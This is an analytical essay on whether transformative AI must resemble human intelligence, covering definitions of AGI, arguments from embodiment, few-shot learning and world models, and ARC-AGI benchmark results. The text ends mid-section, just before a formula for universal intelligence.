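# Does transformative AI require human-like intelligence?

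## What it means to say that transformative AI must be human-like

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some forecasters think AI cannot have an effect that large until it resembles human intelligence. Others think it could transform the economy while working in ways no human mind does. The two groups can agree about everything an AI system gets right and wrong and still disagree about how far off the transformation is. The first group sees failures that a human wouldn't make as a sign that much work remains, while the second thinks those failures may not matter.

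"Human-like" can mean as good as a human or similar to a human, and a system may be one without being the other. People who say that AI "must" be human-like may also be defining a term when they seem to be making a claim about the world.

### Effects and abilities

Holden Karnofsky gave the usual definition of transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined it as AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and he deliberately left room for systems "lacking many abilities humans have". His definition allows for such systems, but that isn't evidence that anyone could build one.

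A definition by effect is hard to apply. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that nobody has specified what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Karnofsky's examples, which help a little, include AI that outperforms humans in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science or engineering. A longer version of his definition, reproduced in part in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, mentions systems that could take over all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing another technology. The definition is therefore about effects, but the examples are about human occupations, and much of the later argument depends on whether that is only a convenient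 way to describe the effects or reflects a real requirement. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, went further by defining a threshold in terms of human work, though they allowed collections of narrow systems to meet it.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do, regardless of the effects of its use. Researchers have never agreed on one definition, but five definitions cover most of what they mean by the term.

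- OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by breadth and by performance. "Competent AGI", the level they think fits most earlier definitions, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.
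- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities, which they take from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results.
- Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence in general, for any agent, as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into a formula.
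- François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system started with and how much experience it has had.

Whether a given system counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, also finds that the systems tested in 2025 fall short of the standard of a well-educated adult. But Subasioglu and Subasioglu's *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a *Nature* article in which Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. It also mentions a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to profits of more than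 $100 billion, a test that does not measure cognition.

AI could be AGI without being transformative, or the reverse. Morris and colleagues count a system as AGI once it has shown that it can do the required tasks, even if nobody deploys it. They note that law, ethics or social resistance might keep a capable system from realising its economic value, so AGI might not be transformative. A set of narrow systems might also meet Gruetzemacher and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, even if none of them had general ability. An argument that AGI must be human-like therefore doesn't establish that transformative AI must be too.

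### Doing and learning, human tasks and all tasks

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, map the competing definitions on two axes. One axis separates systems that can do tasks out of the box from systems that can learn to do them. The other is the range of tasks, which can be all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. They see three clusters of definitions, based on learning across open-ended environments, matching the breadth of human cognition, and economic usefulness. They think most of these definitions are poor goals for the field, partly because they regard human intelligence as specialised. They propose instead a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range.

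Going by their wording, the definitions fall roughly as follows.

| Definition | Doing or learning | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Doing | Human work with economic value |
| Morris and colleagues | Doing, though learning new skills is one of the required tasks | Most non-physical tasks, relative to skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Doing, though storing new memories is one of the ten abilities | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult |
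| Legg and Hutter | Open to dispute | All computable environments |
| Chollet | Learning | A stated scope of tasks, with humans as the benchmark |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning | Useful tasks inside and outside the human range |

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives more weight to learning than Goldfeder and colleagues allow when they fault it for stressing ability over adaptability. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence "seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible" within the constraints of the problem. They add that an agent with enough time could manage by trying vast numbers of solutions, which would take little intelligence.

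Both axes matter to whether transformative AI must be human-like. Someone might accept that a machine can do a company's accounts using methods unlike a human's, but deny that such a machine could learn a new job as quickly as a new employee does. A claim about human work also differs from a claim about every capable agent in every environment, so evidence for one may not support the other.

The map has no axis for how a system gets its results. Goldfeder and colleagues consider a third axis, from observable capability to subjective understanding, but set it aside because the objection that a machine lacks real experience gives engineers no falsifiable test. A system's method is separate from its experience, though. An engineer can study how a program multiplies two numbers without deciding whether the program experiences anything.

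### As good as a human, or similar to one

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level from human-like AI. A human-level system matches or exceeds human accuracy, while a human-like system resembles people in its pattern of performance, including its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. Subasioglu and Subasioglu make nearly the same distinction, between thinking as well as humans and thinking in the way humans do, and call the two "logically independent". A system can reach human level using methods people don't use, and it can also work the way people do and still perform badly.

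Suppose that some adults and two computer programs work through the same hundred long multiplications, and that the typical adult and both programs get ninety right. The adults make mistakes on the problems with many carried digits, and they tend to know when they might be wrong. Program A gets the same problems wrong and reports low confidence in those answers. Program B gets all of those problems right, but it reports complete confidence in wrong answers to ten others that any adult would find trivial. Both programs are at human level on this test because they score the same as the typical adult. Only program A is human-like, and so far we have seen only its outward behaviour.

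Program A could produce its answers in more than one way. It might multiply digit by digit and carry, as children learn at school, and lose track when there is too much to carry. Or it might compute every product exactly and then use a statistical model of human mistakes to decide which answers to make wrong. An examiner who saw only the answers could not tell which method it used, though no person multiplies in the second way.

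Even if program A follows the school method, its inner mechanism may differ from ours. A person keeps the carried digit in working memory, using neurons. A program might keep it in a single slot of computer memory, or as a pattern across thousands of numbers in an artificial neural network. Researchers call such a pattern a representation, meaning the internal form in which a brain or network encodes something about its input.

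An AI system can be human-like in three grades, in its behaviour and errors, in its method, and in its internal mechanism. We call the method and mechanism together the system's route to a result. The grades are close to a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 and that Ying and colleagues adopt. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical material that carries them out. The main difference is that Marr groups representations with procedures, while we count them as part of the mechanism because finding them usually means looking inside the system. On either scheme, a system can be human-like at one level without being human-like at the others. Ying and colleagues note that a system could reach human-like judgments through wholly non-human representations.

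Chess shows that a task can seem to require human thought, even to the people best placed to judge, when it doesn't. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that someone might find a device that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg, "quite different from humans in its methods", but they saw no sign of one. Machines went on to beat the best human players, and Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that chess can largely be reduced to brute-force search. This one example doesn't tell us how other tasks will turn out.

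Benchmark results also show the difference between level and likeness. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine AI benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgment, and compared the answers with the official labels. On average, people agreed with the labels 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A program with a perfect score on these benchmarks would have differed from the human participants on about three answers in ten. Some of the labels may be wrong, and we shouldn't expect the same result for arithmetic, but a high score on a test of "human" abilities is still weak evidence of likeness, even in behaviour.

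Judgments of humour or social appropriateness often have no correct answer apart from how people respond, so a system that does well on them must produce outputs that resemble people's. Ying and colleagues contrast these tasks with theorem proving and protein structure prediction, where copying human errors could be a drawback. If AI must make such judgments well to be transformative, its behaviour must be somewhat human-like, but any process could produce that behaviour.

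### Two arguments for likeness

There are two quite different reasons to think that transformative AI must be human-like. One begins from the work that AI would have to do. Call it the task claim:

1. AI can transform society only if it does certain tasks that humans now do.
2. A system can do those tasks only by human-like routes.
3. Therefore transformative AI will do those tasks by human-like routes.

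The other begins from what it takes to be a capable agent of any kind, human, artificial or otherwise. Call it the universal-features claim, with F standing for whichever features its defender has in mind:

1. Any sufficiently capable being has features F.
2. Humans have features F.
3. Transformative AI is sufficiently capable.
4. Therefore transformative AI shares features F with humans.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, but the conclusions differ in scope. The task claim implies that AI must do the tasks in question in a human-like way, though the same system could also have any number of abilities that are not human-like. The universal-features claim implies only that AI must share F with humans. If F is the ability to learn from experience, then humans and transformative AI will both learn from experience, but the ways they do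 it may have nothing else in common. On this view, humans and AI are alike because both must meet the same requirement, not because AI has to copy humans.

The opposing position, the dissimilarity view, is that AI can be capable enough to transform the world while differing deeply from human intelligence. It contradicts the task claim if the human-like routes in question involve a deep enough similarity to human intelligence. It may be compatible with the universal-features claim, because someone can believe that every capable agent plans and learns, and also that a transformative AI could otherwise be about as foreign to us as anything we can imagine.

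### What a definition cannot supply

Defining AGI as AI that can do what humans do sets a standard of performance. This does not by itself establish the task claim, because the further claim that a system must be human-like to meet that standard needs its own support. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work but does not specify how. Morris and colleagues make this a principle, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", and conclude that an AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from researchers at Google, begins with a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition, but it requires an AGI only to match human performance in them.

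Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to measuring human-likeness. They worry that a system could pass a general test by using a strong ability to make up for a missing one, so they test separately for the abilities that psychologists find in people. Two systems with the same total score can therefore have very different profiles, and the profile shows something about how human-like a system is that the total does not. But systems earn their scores by answering questions and completing exercises, so a machine that remembered a story by some unfamiliar means would still pass the memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they are defining "human-level AI" and that their score does not directly predict automation.

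Some definitions require a human-like design. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reserve the name "True Intelligence" for systems with a particular architecture drawn from human cognition, including a way of combining the senses in a body and a layer that coordinates many interconnected expert parts. They argue that performance tests confuse what a system is capable of with what it happened to encounter in training, and that a definition based only on performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. Both points have some force as reasons to aim research at human-like systems, but they leave open whether unhuman systems could transform the world. The two researchers call their definition a stipulation, and they allow that a system which merely mimics an ability could be more useful than one that has it. If we adopted their definition, true intelligence would be human-like by stipulation,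 but we still wouldn't know whether AI must be human-like to transform the economy.

We might also discover that a task requires a particular route. Morris and colleagues do not require robotic bodies for AGI, but they accept that a system might turn out to need a body to gain the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks demand. That would be a finding about what a task requires, which is the kind of finding needed to support the task claim.

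### The premises in dispute

The task claim depends largely on which tasks an AI must be able to do to be transformative. If it must do nearly everything people do at work, those tasks will include the ones that are hardest for a system unlike humans. If automating part of scientific research would be enough, the AI could need to do only a few tasks, and the hardest ones might not be among them. The definition of transformative AI doesn't settle which tasks are required, because it mentions none.

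The word "only" in the premise about routes is just as important. It might mean that no other route exists, or that other routes would take more computation, data or time than developers have, as when a program could in principle solve a problem by trying every answer. It might also mean merely that developers will find the human-like route first. The weaker readings are easier to defend, but they support a weaker "must", which cheaper computers or a new method could overturn. The premise also depends on how human-like the AI must be. The claim that people and machines must use similar methods is weaker than the claim that they must have similar representations, and evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one.

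The main issue with the universal-features claim is what goes into F. Adding features to F makes the likeness to humans more interesting, but it also makes it harder to show that every capable being must have them all. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent that could not reason, plan or learn from experience would be less able to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments, so these capacities are plausible candidates for F. But they define intelligence as the *effect* of capacities, without listing any that an agent must have, and they say that it could arise from capacities humans lack.

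A second issue is what counts as "sufficiently capable". In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Someone who includes long-term memory in F can say that GPT-5 was not yet sufficiently capable. That may be right, but if it is right by definition, no evidence could count against the claim. The threshold therefore has to be set independently of F, and for transformative AI the natural threshold is whatever ability would in fact bring about the transformation.

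Finally, the argument is about a capable *being*, and transformative AI may not be one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count narrow systems as transformative AI if together they replace enough human labour, even if no single system can do much. A defender of universal features then has to say whether the premise applies to each system, to the collection, or to the collection together with the people who run it.

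## The claim that human tasks demand human-like routes

Anyone who makes the task claim has to explain why a system unlike us would fail at work that people do well. The three main explanations are that the system might lack the experience of a human life, that it might learn poorly when examples are scarce, and that it might lack a particular capacity, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Each explanation implies that the system must resemble us in a different way, and each covers different tasks, so a good argument about jokes or household chores may not apply to accounting or drug discovery.

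### A lifetime of associations

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. French (1990) argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass. His argument depends on what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers reveal the unconscious network of associations a person builds up over a lifetime.

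One of French's examples uses the standard finding in psychology that people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". Before the test, the interrogator measures many such effects in a sample of people. She then tests both candidates the same way and picks as human the one whose times are closer to the sample's average. He thought that programmers could not realistically set all these association strengths in advance. Even the associations involved in baking a cake depend on the order in which people break eggs and open ovens.

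If someone objects that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can ask questions that look more ordinary, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expected people to find the cereal name awful and the bear's name rather cute, since "Flugly" brings to mind "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. The interrogator could also ask people to rate purses as weapons, or dry leaves as hiding places. French concluded that banning such questions would also mean banning questions about categories and analogies, which any serious test of intelligence would need.

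French wrote that a human network of associations is "definitely not necessary to intelligence in general", although he believed that every intelligence needs some such network. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Its associations with bicycles, trousers and crowded hallways would differ from ours, and enough questions would expose it, but nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. He also described islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They certify a flying machine only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar, so jets and helicopters fail their test.

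French's argument therefore covers tasks in which success means responding as a person from a particular culture would. Some of these tasks are paid work, and his examples include judging jokes and advertising slogans. The tasks themselves require only human-like behaviour. French concludes that they also require a human-like mechanism by adding the premise that only a human life could produce that behaviour.

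Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed that the Turing test was too strong but rejected that premise. He thought a computer without a body could get the associations from text. His program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often two words appear together, compared with how often they would by chance:

association(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a and b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

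The result is zero if the words are statistically independent and rises as they appear together more often. For "Flugly", Turney counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear" on suitable pages. On a scale from one to ten, the name scored one for a glamorous actress, two for an accountant in a comedy and ten for a teddy bear, the same order French had given. The evidence was thin, because the actress's score came from one page and the accountant's from four. A published reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed on other simple questions because it could not handle relations and context.

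Large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting text, do far better than Turney's program. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants judged it to be the human 73% of the time. Without that persona, they did so 36% of the time. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine.

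A short chat with a stranger is much easier than the test French had in mind, in which the interrogator compares the candidates with a sample of people. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) came closer to French's test in *The Grounding Gap*. They asked 21 language models what came to mind for abstract nouns, sorted the answers into categories such as bodily experience, emotion and verbal association, and correlated the results with people's answers. The best model reached a correlation of 0.37, while they estimated that two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and mentioned inner states less than people did. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

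But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate words on named dimensions such as colour, emotion or morality, the best one reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. French's rating games are more like this exercise, so his interrogator might now need many more questions than he expected. We think he was right that living a human life shapes people's judgements in ways that text does not fully capture. But Jones and Bergen's results suggest that a system can miss much of this and still talk well enough for many purposes.

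### Bodies and physical skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued more broadly that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a society more or less like ours, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus*. His first target was software that applied explicit rules to a store of facts. He argued that an experienced driver sees what the situation calls for without consulting rules. A program with only facts would need rules about which facts were relevant, and then more rules about when to apply those rules.

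Neural networks avoid part of this objection because they learn from examples without anyone writing the rules. But *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1980s essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus on symbolic and network-based AI, points out that any set of examples can support many generalisations. A network will generalise as we would only if it shares our sense of which similarities matter. The essay traces that sense to human needs, emotions and vulnerable bodies.

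This argument is better than the one about rules, but people write down much of what they find relevant, and language models learn from what they write. How much the models learn this way seems to depend on the subject. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes a study in which Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,000 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities such as pleasantness, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. Models that had also trained on images did better on the vision-related ratings. An earlier version of that research, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (2023), raised the possibility that partial access to the senses would be enough for human-like concepts. If so, a machine might need some contact with the physical world but not a body like ours.

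Dreyfus's contemporaries in AI were not persuaded. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wanted to build intelligent machines without any prejudice towards making them "simple, biological, or humanoid", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none existed. Papert's criticism applies to any argument that only a human-like route can work. But many early researchers were far too confident, and imagining an algorithm doesn't show that it will work.

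Dreyfus's argument has held up best for physical work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers more easily than they could match "a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. We don't notice how hard the older skills are because we use them without conscious effort. Our intuitions about which tasks need a human mind are therefore unreliable, and lead us to overestimate the difficulty of chess and underestimate that of clearing a table.

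The paradox shows that some tasks took a lot of design work, but not that evolution's design is the only one possible. Several other features make physical work hard for any system. A robot has to act in time, whether or not it has finished calculating. Nobody has a record of touch and force as large as the web's record of language, and collecting one has to be done in real time and damages equipment. Many mistakes can't be undone. Kitchens and building sites also suit human hands and heights, which is a reason to give a robot roughly human reach, but not a human mind.

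Engineers can also change the task. A dishwasher doesn't wash plates the way a person does, and people adapt to it by loading it and buying dishwasher-safe plates. Driverless taxis work in areas their operators have chosen, with help from remote staff. They are a commercial service, but they fall well short of a driver who can take any car down any road.

Dreyfus thinks a machine would need a human kind of body and life, and he expects that it would then behave like humans and use similar methods. His argument is most plausible for manual skill and for judging what matters to people in a given situation, and least plausible for tasks with fixed rules and a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem.

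### Learning from a few examples

Even if a machine did not need to live a human life, it might still need to learn as people do, because people learn new things from very little evidence. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) makes this case. For example, someone who sees a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise it in other handwriting, break it into strokes and invent new characters in the same style.

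Their other main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps across ice floes to build an igloo. An early game-playing network from Google's DeepMind had about 924 hours of practice at each game, while the professional player used for comparison had about two. The network scored less than a tenth as well as the person at Frostbite. Later versions came close to the human score but still needed hundreds of hours of practice. Lake and colleagues also noted that a person can immediately switch to a new goal, such as dying as fast as possible or touching every floe exactly once. The network had learned to maximise points and would have had to train again for a new goal.

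They explained the difference by what people bring to a new problem and what they learn from it. Small children already expect solid objects to persist and to block one another (intuitive physics), and they treat other people as having goals (intuitive psychology). When people meet something new, they use parts they already know to build a causal model, a mental account of what produces what they observe. They can then work out the result of an action they have never tried, which someone who has learned only which events tend to occur together often can't do.

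In this argument, a machine must resemble humans in method and, to some extent, in representation, but it doesn't need neurons, a body or human feelings. The argument covers tasks where data is scarce or the goal keeps changing, which includes much of management, research and repair work. Lake and colleagues recommended the human approach because people were still the best available example of how to solve such problems. They didn't claim to have shown that nothing else could work, so they support the weaker reading of "only", in which other routes exist but take too many resources.

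Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published a reply in the same year, *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves*. They accepted the list of ingredients, including the need for internal models, but objected to researchers building the models by hand, because nobody has a ready-made formal model of most real situations. They wanted machines to form their own models. Both sides therefore agreed that machines should use human-like methods. If machines form their own models, though, we have less reason to expect those models to divide up the world as ours do.

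A modern language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so in one sense it learns as quickly as a person. But it can do this only after training on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Lake and colleagues listed "learning to learn" among their ingredients, and language models seem to have acquired some of it in a very inhuman way.

### Ingredients that current systems may lack

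A more limited version of the task claim is that today's systems lack specific abilities. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named gaps in learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Hassabis was talking about AGI, which he defines as a system with all human cognitive abilities, so a system that lacked something on his list might still be transformative.

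**Data efficiency** is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play, not counting its practice against copies of itself. Some people think this is a fatal weakness, because scientists and journalists constantly deal with things that have few or no precedents. Others reply that a developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as it likes, so a system that needs a thousand working lifetimes to learn bookkeeping could still do the job cheaply. We find this reply convincing for common jobs with plenty of records, but much less so for work in the first month of an epidemic, when the records don't exist.

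**Continual learning** means improving at a job while doing it. Developers usually train a language model and then fix its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model can still use new information placed in its context, the text it is currently working from. A new employee gradually learns which suppliers are unreliable and which rules people ignore. A fixed model could keep notes on such things and reread them, and its developer could retrain it every few months on the experience of all its copies, which human workers cannot pool in the same way. Whether this is enough to match the employee depends on how much of the employee's knowledge can be written down. Facts about suppliers can be, but a feel for when a negotiation is going badly may be harder to put into notes.

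Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a system can't plan without a **world model**, an internal model for predicting the consequences of its actions. He says in Kahn's report that language models succeeded "because language is easy", and points to the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive anywhere. He has since founded a company to pursue a different approach. It trains systems on video, and they are meant to predict what will happen to objects at an abstract level, without filling in every pixel.

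LeCun asks for only a limited likeness to human intelligence. His machine would predict the consequences of its actions, as people do, but it could do so in a very different way. He also thinks human intelligence is specialised, so he doesn't treat it as the model for everything. He says he "cannot imagine" building systems that act in the world without this ability to predict. That invites Papert's complaint, but LeCun gives a reason, which is that planning consists largely of comparing predicted outcomes. The harder question is whether language models already have partial world models that nobody designed. If they do, LeCun may be right that machines need world models but wrong that only a completely different approach can produce them.

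Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks AI needs a closer resemblance to human intelligence than LeCun does. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) and earlier writing, he argues that the human brain runs a powerful general learning algorithm, mostly in the cortex, and that language models lack an equivalent. His main evidence is that humans developed language, mathematics and industry without a more advanced species to copy, while language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing. He expects AI capable of such open-ended invention to learn in a brain-like way.

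Byrnes doesn't expect a brain-like AI to have human-like motives, and he thinks its motives could be alarmingly different from ours. He separates the brain's learning algorithm from the older parts that supply drives such as hunger and the wish for approval, and he thinks engineers could build the first without the second. The tasks he has in mind, such as founding a company or opening a new field of science, are fewer than the tasks people do for pay but matter a great deal to whether AI is transformative. His historical evidence shows that one kind of algorithm can produce a civilisation, but it doesn't rule out other kinds, and language models may not need to reinvent everything from scratch.

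Nobody knows in detail how human intelligence works, which is a difficulty for all these proposals. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be*, write that we don't know how human-like something must be to have general intelligence, and that copying human intelligence may not produce it. They note that researchers cannot yet say what concepts are or how people decide what is relevant. We can observe that people learn continually and that a given AI system does not, but it is much harder to establish that this difference, rather than another, explains a particular failure.

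### What the ARC-AGI puzzles show

Chollet designed a test that bears directly on the arguments about learning. It follows from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He observed that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. The finished skill therefore says little about the intelligence of the system that has it. Leaving out some weighting terms, his formula is:

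intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that practice already covers. If two programs start with the same knowledge and play a card game equally well, one after fifty hands and the other after five million, Chollet counts the first as more intelligent. A third program whose programmer wrote in the whole strategy plays well with no practice, but it gets little credit because its priors are so large. The formula doesn't require a human-like route, although Chollet chose to compare people and machines on tasks that assume only knowledge children acquire early, such as what an object is and how to count.

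He turned the idea into a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow, or to slide each block until it hits a wall. The solver then gets a new grid and must apply the rule to it, getting the result exactly right. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles that often combine several rules. At least two human testers solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all the games.

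The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has reported very fast progress among leading systems.

| Test | Date | Score of a leading system |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The last score, 62.7%, belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes its moves back. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using a different harness with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores, because its standard harness is the same for every provider. The gap between the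 two scores shows how much the surrounding software can contribute, not progress over time. If a missing memory was holding the model back, better handling of its context may have partly made up for it.

These results count against the view that systems built on language models cannot work out unfamiliar rules from little evidence. Defenders of that view could fairly reply that the successful systems are no longer plain text predictors, since they reason at length before answering and rely on other software. But these additions came from ordinary engineering, not from copying a human childhood.

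A high score doesn't show which route a system used, because the test checks only the final grid or the moves. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each original ARC puzzle, keep those that reproduced the examples, and apply them to the new grid. He reached about 50% on a public set of the puzzles with this method, which no person uses to solve them. Ying and colleagues set ARC-AGI apart from the benchmarks they criticise because it has a different goal.

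A score also leaves out part of Chollet's formula. The puzzles limit the experience a solver gets during the test, but the published percentage doesn't account for what a model learned in training, which may include many similar practice puzzles. A model could score 90% and still learn much less efficiently than a child once we count all its training. The games also have small worlds and exact rules, unlike most jobs.

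### Another mechanism for the same job

The main reply to the task claim is that a machine can do the job of a human capacity without having that capacity. It can search a written log instead of remembering what happened last week. It might learn a new game quickly because it has practised on a million others, whereas people do so because they know about objects and goals. Turney made the same reply to French when he replaced a lifetime of experience with word counts. His program was crude, but language models later provided much more convincing evidence for the general point.

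Defenders of the task claim answer that the substitute will work on familiar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones. Two methods can agree on every example a developer has checked and give different answers on the next one. ARC offers some evidence for this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original puzzles, but its preview version scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its skill with one kind of novelty did not carry over to another kind that people handle easily. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap in models that could judge the emotional side of a word when asked but often failed to bring it up unprompted, and in an unfamiliar situation there may be nobody to ask.

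We think this answer is right about many particular systems, but it is too weak to support "only". It shows that some substitutes are brittle, but the task claim is true only if every non-human route is brittle or too expensive to be worth using. A system that had learned the real structure of a problem would cope with new cases even if it represented that structure in a strange way. People also fail on unfamiliar cases, such as driving on the other side of the road. Whether hard tasks have several good solutions is partly a mathematical question, which we discuss later.

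It also matters how quickly developers can fix a failure. Leading scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. If developers can close each such gap that quickly, failing at first on something new is a serious problem only in work that can't wait for the next model. An emergency doctor facing a strange set of symptoms has minutes, while a firm whose invoices change format can usually have a person check the odd ones until an update arrives. The task claim is therefore strongest for work in which surprises are common and urgent, and mishandling them does serious harm. Someone defending it there should name a kind of surprise that non-human routes won't handle before developers have had a chance to train for it. Chollet's puzzles are the best-known attempt to do that, and so far leading systems have failed on each new set at first and later done much better.

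## The claim that every capable being shares universal features

Even if machines can do every human job by unhuman methods, powerful AI might still resemble us in some respects. Birds, bats and aeroplanes fly in different ways, but they all need lift, and intelligence may also have universal requirements. If so, we could learn something about transformative AI before anyone builds it by working out what any capable being needs.

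Some researchers propose that every agent can be measured on a single scale. Others propose that every mind would discover certain ideas, that all learning follows one law, or that all capable beings share a set of working parts or the ability to understand anything. A being could have some of these features without the others, and each would make AI like us in a different respect.

### One scale for every agent

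Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted this definition to cover any agent, so they turned it into a formula. They model an agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is the money. A good player who notices that the coins are biased will start guessing differently.

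The formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment:

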